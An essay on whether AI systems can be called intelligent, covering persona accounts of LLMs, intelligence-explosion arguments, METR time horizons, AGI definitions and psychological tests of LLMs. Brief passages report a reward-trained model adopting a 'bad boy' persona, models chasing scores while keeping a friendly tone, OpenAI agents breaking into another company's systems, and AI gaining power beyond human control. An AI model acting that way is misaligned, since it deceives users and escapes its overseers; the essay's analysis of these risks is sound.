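By the time reinforcement learning begins, an LLM can already simulate people who pursue goals, and adapting one of them may be easier than developing a new kind of agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Wang and colleagues' results support this idea. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning, although the rewards weren't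 based on personas.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which LLMs struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also say the persona account didn't become noticeably less useful to them during 2025, when companies greatly increased this kind of training. This is the impression of three people who work closely with Claude, and nobody has measured it.

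Reinforcement learning should probably weaken the analogy between AI systems and people, but unevenly. It changes whatever affects the reward, so we should expect the largest departures from human behaviour in long technical tasks with an automatic score. A model's conversational manner may change much less, because users already rate a friendly, professional character highly. The same model could sound as human as ever while pursuing a score in ways no person would think of, so a user could infer very little about its aims from its tone.

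## Do claims about AI's power depend on what intelligence is?

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design an even better machine, which could design a better one again, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". But if intelligence is partly a social construction, or a jumble of separate abilities, it's unclear what such a forecast predicts. A sceptic might argue as follows:

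- Intelligence is not a single quantity. It has many dimensions, and people's values decide how much each one counts.
- "Smarter than humans" therefore has no definite meaning.
- So forecasts that AI will become smarter than humans, or explosively smarter, are empty.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a well-known version of this argument in his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He says there is no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, but it is much worse than us at most other things. He expects AI systems to also be better than us at some things and worse at others, so he calls them "extra-human" instead of superhuman. A post in The New Atlantis praises the essay for exposing a "false reification". Gould made a similar criticism of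 psychologists for treating g as a thing.

Kevin Kelly doesn't consistently treat the phrase as meaningless, though. He says superhuman AI is very unlikely but has a probability above zero, and a meaningless forecast has no probability. He also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, which assumes there is some way to rank it. His better arguments are about what engineers will be able to build.

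### Is intelligence like strength?

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that intelligence only has to be real in the way strength is. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would lift more, grip harder and win a fight. Someone who does better at one of these usually does better at the others, so one word can cover them all. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights, so it may be impossible to say which of them is stronger, but the comparison with the grandmother is still meaningful.

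Alexander would give up the word "strength" if arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated. He thinks the word "intelligence" is worth keeping because mental abilities are also related. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands.

But the people who take the SAT nearly all have working memories, a grasp of language and some way of perceiving the questions. AI systems can lack whole functions. An LLM might get the top score in a written exam on football but be unable to take the practical exam, while a self-driving car couldn't take the written one. Asking which is smarter would be pointless. The strong correlations among LLMs' test scores don't undermine this objection, because they come from tests that all the LLMs could take.

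The objection is weaker against comparisons between older and newer LLMs. Developers have added vision and the use of software tools to systems that once handled only text. More computing power and data also tend to improve many abilities together.

Whether "smarter than humans" has a definite meaning depends partly on which system we are talking about. Today's best LLMs are better than people at some things and worse at others, so the answer depends on how much each ability counts, as it does when comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger. If a future system did better than the best people at nearly everything, we would not need to weigh the abilities, just as we don't when comparing Tyson with a grandmother.

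Kevin Kelly doubts that anyone will build a superhuman general-purpose system. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine. This is often true, but a superhuman system would only have to beat people. A phone takes worse photos than a professional camera and computes more slowly than a server, yet it records a scene more accurately than any painter and does arithmetic faster than any mathematician. Trade-offs are also strictest when resources are fixed. A developer with ten times the computing power may be able to improve several abilities without making others worse.

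### Taking out the word

One way to test whether a forecast is empty is to restate it without "smart" or "intelligent" and see what is left.

| Forecast | Restatement | What the restatement needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be smarter than us | One system will outperform the best people at nearly every task on a list | A list of tasks |
| AI is getting smarter exponentially | The length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling | A way to measure length, and a standard of success |
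| AI will be as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse | No clear restatement | A single scale on which we can compare the sizes of gaps |
| There will be an intelligence explosion | AI systems will build better AI developers, which will build better ones again | A feedback loop in which the gains don't fade |

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defines superintelligence by comparison with the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse. We can agree that a person is smarter than a mouse because the person is better at so many things. But to say that another gap is equally large, we would need to know how far apart the person and the mouse are, and we can't learn that from a list of tasks.

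METR's time horizons show how a claim about growing intelligence can be restated as a claim about tasks. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The report's figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

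METR could find this without a theory of intelligence. Kevin Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals, and for these tasks there now is some. But completing tasks that are twice as long doesn't make a model twice as intelligent. If the horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, the growth is exponential when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort.

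The measure has limits:

- METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.
- An even chance of success isn't good enough for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long.
- The human times depend on who does the work. When METR tested this on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it.
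- Small differences in the trend matter a lot. Doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, while doubling every 4.2 months, which the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 for the 80% horizon, multiplies it by about 7.

These are good reasons to be careful with METR's figures, but a better definition of intelligence wouldn't remove any of them. To address them, researchers would need longer tasks, more kinds of work and more data.

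### A capacity that produces more of itself

The intelligence explosion is harder to restate, because it is a claim about how abilities cause further abilities. Chalmers does it with two capacities. G is a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and H is something we care about, such as a particular reasoning ability. His argument needs three assumptions:

- We can create a system with more G than we have.
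- When G increases, the ability to create systems with G increases at least in proportion.
- Any level of H will come with a high enough level of G.

Suppose the first new system has δ times as much G as we do. By the second assumption, it can create a system with at least δ times as much G as it has itself. After n generations,

G of the latest system ≥ δⁿ × our G

If δ is 1.1, G grows a hundredfold by the 49th generation. By the third assumption, H can reach any level if G grows enough.

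Chalmers adds that G needn't improve H in the same system. For example, a better designer of AI systems may be no happier than a worse one but may be better at creating happy systems. He also says the explosion will happen only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, prevents systems from using their abilities.

This version doesn't require a single scale for all minds, which answers the sceptic's main complaint. It still requires a scale for G, because "in proportion" is meaningful only if ratios of G are. Chalmers concedes that his original argument could succeed with one measure of intelligence and fail with a rescaled one, such as a logarithm. Measuring G by something with practical consequences, such as how many months a system takes to design its successor, helps because people who disagree about what intelligence is could still agree that the time had fallen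 from six months to three.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. He thinks gains are more likely to grow than shrink, because small differences in ability among people seem to make a large difference to what they design.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that growth assumptions like this one have too little support. One piece of evidence for his view is a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research becomes harder at a similar rate, each generation of systems might need to be much better than the last just to keep progress steady. This objection applies equally to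 the version with "intelligence" and the version with G.

Alexander gives a deliberately dull example of a feedback loop. Someone locks steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone strong enough can take the steroids and become stronger. Alexander uses the example to show that the idea of an explosion makes sense, not that one will happen. The example also shows how a loop can stop, since getting stronger yields no more steroids once the box is empty.

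The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that the loop would start. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes him pointing out that people with IQs of 160 have never managed to raise somebody else's from 70 to 100. Alexander's partial counterexample is that adding iodine to people's diets raised average IQ by a few points. More importantly, developers redesign and retrain AI models all the time, which nobody can do to a human brain. Chiang is right, though, that a very intelligent system might not be good at making others intelligent, so sceptics about the explosion should ask about that ability in particular.

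Kevin Kelly has another objection, to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one can find out how cells age by thinking about it, because the experiments take months or years. Suppose experiments take up a share w of a project's time and can't be hurried, while AI makes the rest s times as fast. The whole project then becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

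times as fast. If experiments take a quarter of the time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project only about three times as fast, and even instant thinking can't make it more than four times as fast.

He thinks the same is true of research on intelligence, which also needs data and trial and error. But AI experiments mostly run on computers, so better chips and programs can speed them up in a way that isn't possible with living cells. His objection is therefore stronger against the idea of an AI quickly curing ageing than against the idea of one quickly improving AI.

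### Power and control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. Our bodies and brains are much like those of our distant ancestors, but we can change the planet's climate because of better technology and more knowledge.

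However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they don't dismiss forecasts of very capable AI as empty. They describe the worry about superintelligence as a claim that growing capabilities will give AI systems more power, which will lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can stop the systems from gaining power, so they try to give the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the systems' power with measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

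This disagreement would be the same without the word "intelligence". The OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems whether or not we call them intelligent. How well Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies work depends on how often such safeguards fail and whether companies will pay for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. That seems right about ability. A chess player who copies every move from a computer will play exactly as well as the computer while contributing nothing. Her power depends on whether she can overrule the computer and can tell when she should. The comparison therefore gives little reassurance without evidence that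 people will keep real control.

According to the same reply, human power originally came from intelligence, because our ancestors needed it to invent their technology. People 50,000 years ago had similar brains but far less power, which is compatible with this argument because intelligence was probably necessary but took a long time to have much effect. An AI system might not need as long, because it would start with the knowledge and technology that people have already built up.

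Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that LLMs had overtaken the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but matching people isn't clearly outperforming them. On persuasion, it cites a study in which GPT-4 usually beat people in debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But people may lose nothing by changing their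 minds in a debate, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI could talk them into something harmful.

### Who benefits from a definition?

Definitions of AGI can still affect who gets money and authority. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people often present choosing a definition as a technical matter when it is also political. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to count things that people value for reasons other than money, but left out physical tasks. A machine that could care for a frail person at home would get little credit under some of these definitions.

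A system can even stop meeting a definition of AGI without changing. To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a machine takes over a task, the task usually becomes cheaper, and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. The same system might therefore be able to do most of the valuable work in one decade and a much smaller share of it in the next.

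Sometimes a contract depends on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts confirmed that it had achieved AGI. The panel's decision could therefore be worth a great deal of money, but it wouldn't change what the model can do.

Definitions can change what later systems can do. A company that defines its goal as economically valuable work will probably spend more on training models to write software than on training them to comfort people. In Haslanger's terms, the definition helps cause the abilities but doesn't constitute them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that if only large companies set such goals, they will use their power to impose their values without anyone else's agreement. They want the public to have more say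 in what the goals are.

That is a reasonable demand whether or not the forecasts are right. A company may prefer a definition because it attracts investors. This is a good reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Someone who rejects OpenAI's definition of AGI as too narrow may still lose her job to a system that meets it. If AI comes to do most paid work, it will matter even more who chose that goal and who receives the money.

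## How can an unfamiliar artificial mind be judged fairly?

People who agree on which abilities matter still have to find out whether a particular system has them. Psychologists have the same problem with babies and animals, which can't explain their answers and often fail tests for irrelevant reasons. First impressions don't help much either, since a monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified. In 2023, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank suggested that researchers use the methods of his field on LLMs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, turns this idea into six principles, and the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova has published a list of dos and don'ts. A procedure that draws on all three might go like this:

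- State the ability precisely enough that a test could show it to be missing.
- List other ways the system could produce the same behaviour.
- Test people and the system under comparable conditions.
- Vary the details of the test.
- Study the mistakes.
- Inspect the internal mechanism where possible.
- Predict how the system will do in new cases before trying them.

Mitchell uses an experiment on babies to show why rival explanations matter. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape that kept failing to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies later reached for the helpful puppet, which suggested that they preferred kindness. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only when it got help. When the climber bounced in both scenes, babies chose the two puppets equally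 often. Hamlin replied that Scarf's version made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research needs more exchanges like this one.

### Can language models track beliefs?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether LLMs can track people's beliefs. To do this, a system must work out what someone thinks from what she has seen and heard, even if she is wrong, and use that to predict what she will do. This definition doesn't require the system to care about her or have experiences. Lin recommends describing LLMs' abilities in such functional terms, so that crediting a model with a skill doesn't imply that it has desires or moral standing.

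The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new tasks similar to the story of Sally's marble. In one, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. Each task also included versions in which the character knew the truth, and versions with the two contents swapped. A model got credit for a task only if it handled all eight versions correctly. Guessing between two answers would succeed once in 256 tries (1/2⁸), and always repeating the label would fail whenever the character knew the truth.

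GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier studies. Models from early 2022 or earlier solved none. Kosinski's controls make it unlikely that GPT-4 got its score through luck or the simplest tricks. But psychologists have published many stories of this kind, so a model could have learned how they usually end.

Tomer Ullman tested this possibility in 2023 by altering stories from an early version of Kosinski's work. In one version, he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag contained chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label or had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

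Changing the popcorn to beans shouldn't affect the model's answer about what Sam knows, but making the bag transparent should. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a model that ignores every small change would pass a test with only irrelevant ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a set of belief questions that researchers reworded to remove accidental clues. Models did worse on the reworded questions, perhaps because they had relied on the clues or because the new wording was harder. Giving both versions to people would help separate these explanations.

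### Caution and confusion

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave several tests of this kind to LLMs and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them, but did badly at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new home and says the curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information.

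The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. Its low score therefore seems to have reflected caution about answering rather than confusion about Lisa. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original questions, but further stories suggested that it was simply inclined to say that people didn't know things. Judged by the first test alone, Llama 2 would have seemed to understand these situations better than GPT-4.

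Unequal time to think can also make a comparison unfair. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it easily with pen and paper. Similarly, an LLM may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out its reasoning first. A fair test report should include how much reasoning the model was allowed to do.

In other cases, the mistakes suggest what went wrong. In 2024, Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to see where models failed. The models often didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent bag will recognise what is in it. It's debatable whether this is a failure to track beliefs or a gap in common sense, since knowing what people believe depends largely on knowing what they can see.

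In longer stories, a model may also lose track of where the objects are before it reasons about what anyone believes. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) tests this by having separate software keep a formal record of the events, which improves models' scores substantially. Mistakes that remain when the record is correct are better evidence that a model can't reason about beliefs. But people who use the model without this software will still encounter its tracking mistakes.

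### Looking inside, and predicting new cases

In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined how a version of Llama 3 answers questions about short stories in which two characters each do something to an object, sometimes without seeing each other. They found that the model internally links each character to an object and its state, and looks up that link when a question asks about the character. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also uses the second character's action to update what the first one believes. When the researchers changed parts of this internal activity, the model's answers changed as they had predicted. This result is hard to explain if the model was only repeating familiar endings. But the stories were very simple, and other models may work differently.

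Researchers who can't look inside a model can ask it to explain its answers, although earlier experiments on addition show that such explanations can be wrong. Mitchell's group did this with simplified versions of Chollet's grid puzzles. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models solved one, they did so about 70% of the time, a difference that counting correct grids would not have shown. One model's rule used the numbers that stood for colours in its prompt, although the choice of numbers was supposed to be arbitrary. The stated rules almost always matched the grids that the models produced, so they probably reflect something about how the models reached their answers.

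A model that really tracks beliefs should also be able to use them to predict actions. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote stories to test this. In one, a woman takes a can of crisps to the till without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o usually answered correctly that she didn't know, but it often predicted that she would report the mould instead of paying. So its answers about beliefs were a poor guide to how well it would predict actions.

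Later models do better on some of these tests. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include an experiment with GPT-5 based on a 2007 study by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. In the scenario, someone leaves an object in a blue container, and somebody else moves it while she is away. Adults who know that it is now in a red container tend to overestimate the chance that she will look there, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. GPT-5 put the chance that she would look in the blue container at about 100%, whether or not the researchers told it the new location and however much reasoning they allowed. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. It put the chance at 43% without the new location and about 77% with it.

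GPT-5 doesn't share the human bias, which suggests that it does the task differently from people, but not that it does it worse. Another reason its perfect answers are weaker evidence than they look is that its training data may have included the puzzle, since the 2007 study was public long before GPT-5 was trained.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it tests whether models can plan actions that lead someone to hold a particular belief. In its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, and Claude Opus 4.1 36%. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and people could be due to chance. Two older and smaller Claude models almost never succeeded.

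It's reasonable to say that some LLMs can track beliefs in short, clear stories, and that GPT-5 could also act on them in at least one set of tasks. The evidence is weaker for long stories with many characters. *Algorithmic Primitives* reports that leading models often pass short tests like Sally's but do substantially worse than people on the harder ones. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results may understate what newer models can do.

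### When the same score means different things

The question about Lisa's curtains measured understanding in people, but in GPT-4 it partly measured caution. Psychologists try to avoid this by checking for *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a standard definition, which we can write as

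P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A test is invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose GPT-4 understands Lisa as well as a typical person does but is less likely to commit to an answer. It will then get a lower score for the same understanding, so the test isn't invariant. Sühr and colleagues compare careless use of human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

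For similar reasons, an IQ score may not mean the same thing for an LLM as it does for a person. Many IQ tests ask people to repeat a list of digits from memory. Most adults can manage about seven, and those who manage more also tend to be better at reasoning, so the task helps to estimate general ability. But an LLM can copy a list of 50 digits because the list is still in its prompt, so its success is almost no evidence of how well it reasons.

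Suppose a simple test averages three parts, on each of which the average person scores 100:

| | Vocabulary | Repeating digits | New puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 135 | 125 | 130 | 130 |
| LLM | 150 | 150 | 90 | 130 |

Both averages are correct, but someone who knew only the averages would expect the two test-takers to be equally good at new puzzles. That would usually be a sensible guess about two people with the same average, because people who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the other two.

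Personality tests have an even simpler problem, because a model can get an ordinary score by agreeing with every statement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes research in which LLMs tended to agree both with statements about themselves and with the opposite statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for "I am outgoing". For "I am quiet", the test reverses the scale, so the same answer counts as 6 − 4 = 2, and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model can look like a typical person.

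Researchers usually check for invariance by comparing the two groups' factor loadings, the numbers that link each question to the hidden trait. This is difficult with LLMs. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that they don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis. The alternative is to check whether scores predict behaviour. The same study gave 17 LLMs human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sühr and colleagues cite it as evidence that the scores poorly predict how models behave in related tasks.

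The title of Sühr and colleagues' paper goes further than their argument requires. A model that passes a medical exam has answered those questions correctly, whatever the exam measures in people. But we can't assume that it also has the other abilities that a doctor with the same mark would have. The same caution applies to people, since children's scores on the English vocabulary test in Usenge depended heavily on how much time they spent at school.

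### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) Chen and his colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one "that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on the basis of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argue that we should judge machines the same way.

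Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues consider. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad, and the highest is a revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels and that hardly any humans reach the third. Those who replied disagree with them partly about the facts and partly about the standard.

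One disagreement about the standard is whether general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't, because we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. By contrast, Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, count embodiment and self-awareness among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous discussion of Chen and colleagues' comment, Daniel Story objects that they change their standard, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it anthropocentric to include the tasks humans do with their bodies.

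Another disagreement is over whether intelligence requires independent goals. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus count it against LLMs that they lack lasting goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, but reply that an oracle could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. More experiments wouldn't settle this, because the two sides largely agree about what the systems do.

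Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, citing Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. But that definition gives every agent a score without setting a threshold for generality, so it can't show that LLMs fall short. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

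The most important factual disagreement is about how well LLMs cope with unfamiliar situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models that do well on tests get much worse when conditions change modestly. They cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were using something other than the patient's details. Researchers can test this directly by choosing new cases in advance and varying them, as Ullman did with the bag.

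They also cite Loru and colleagues' comparison of how people and LLMs rate news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. This is a better criticism than pointing to the models' mistakes, because people make mistakes too, and researchers can keep measuring this difference as models change. Other parts of their case are weaker. They say LLMs struggle with long tasks, but METR's results suggest this is becoming less true. They also cite evidence that few companies have made much money from AI, which may be due as much to the companies as to the models.

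Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks it is wrong to treat people and LLMs as two black boxes. He says we have no explanation for what people do other than intelligence, but we know that LLMs work by predicting tokens, and this explains their behaviour without intelligence. In his view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it does.

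Vannacci overstates what we know. Lin warns against confusing the way a model was trained with what the finished system can do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about evolution, which produced human thought even though its "objectives" are as simple as survival and reproduction. Prakash and colleagues had to examine Llama 3 itself to find out whether it keeps a record of what each character believes, because knowing that it predicts tokens didn't settle the question.

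A more serious problem with Vannacci's standard is that people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day fully explained how the brain produces behaviour. It would be odd if we stopped being intelligent because someone had worked out how we do it, though Turing noticed that people tend to see less intelligence in behaviour they can explain.

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument for treating people and machines differently, similar to Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument. He says that we should check fruit in a shop more carefully if we know someone has been making convincing imitations, and that it is no more biased to consider whether an answer came from a human brain or a computer. He is right, and this is a good reason to check whether a model has memorised a test.

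But Maudlin also says that no performance could be enough by itself, because the imaginary machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation could match it. He thinks a system must produce its answers in a way that is appropriately similar to ours. Whether an LLM works more like that machine or more like a person is partly a factual question, which experiments like Prakash's can help answer. How similar to us it must be is a question about the standard, which Maudlin doesn't answer, and he admits that we don't understand how we produce our own answers.

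Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the discussion, questions Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. They acknowledge that some people think nothing has it, but set this view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. If those people are right, the question in the comment's title has no good answer for people or machines, but we could still find out whether a model understands that Lisa didn't know about the curtains.
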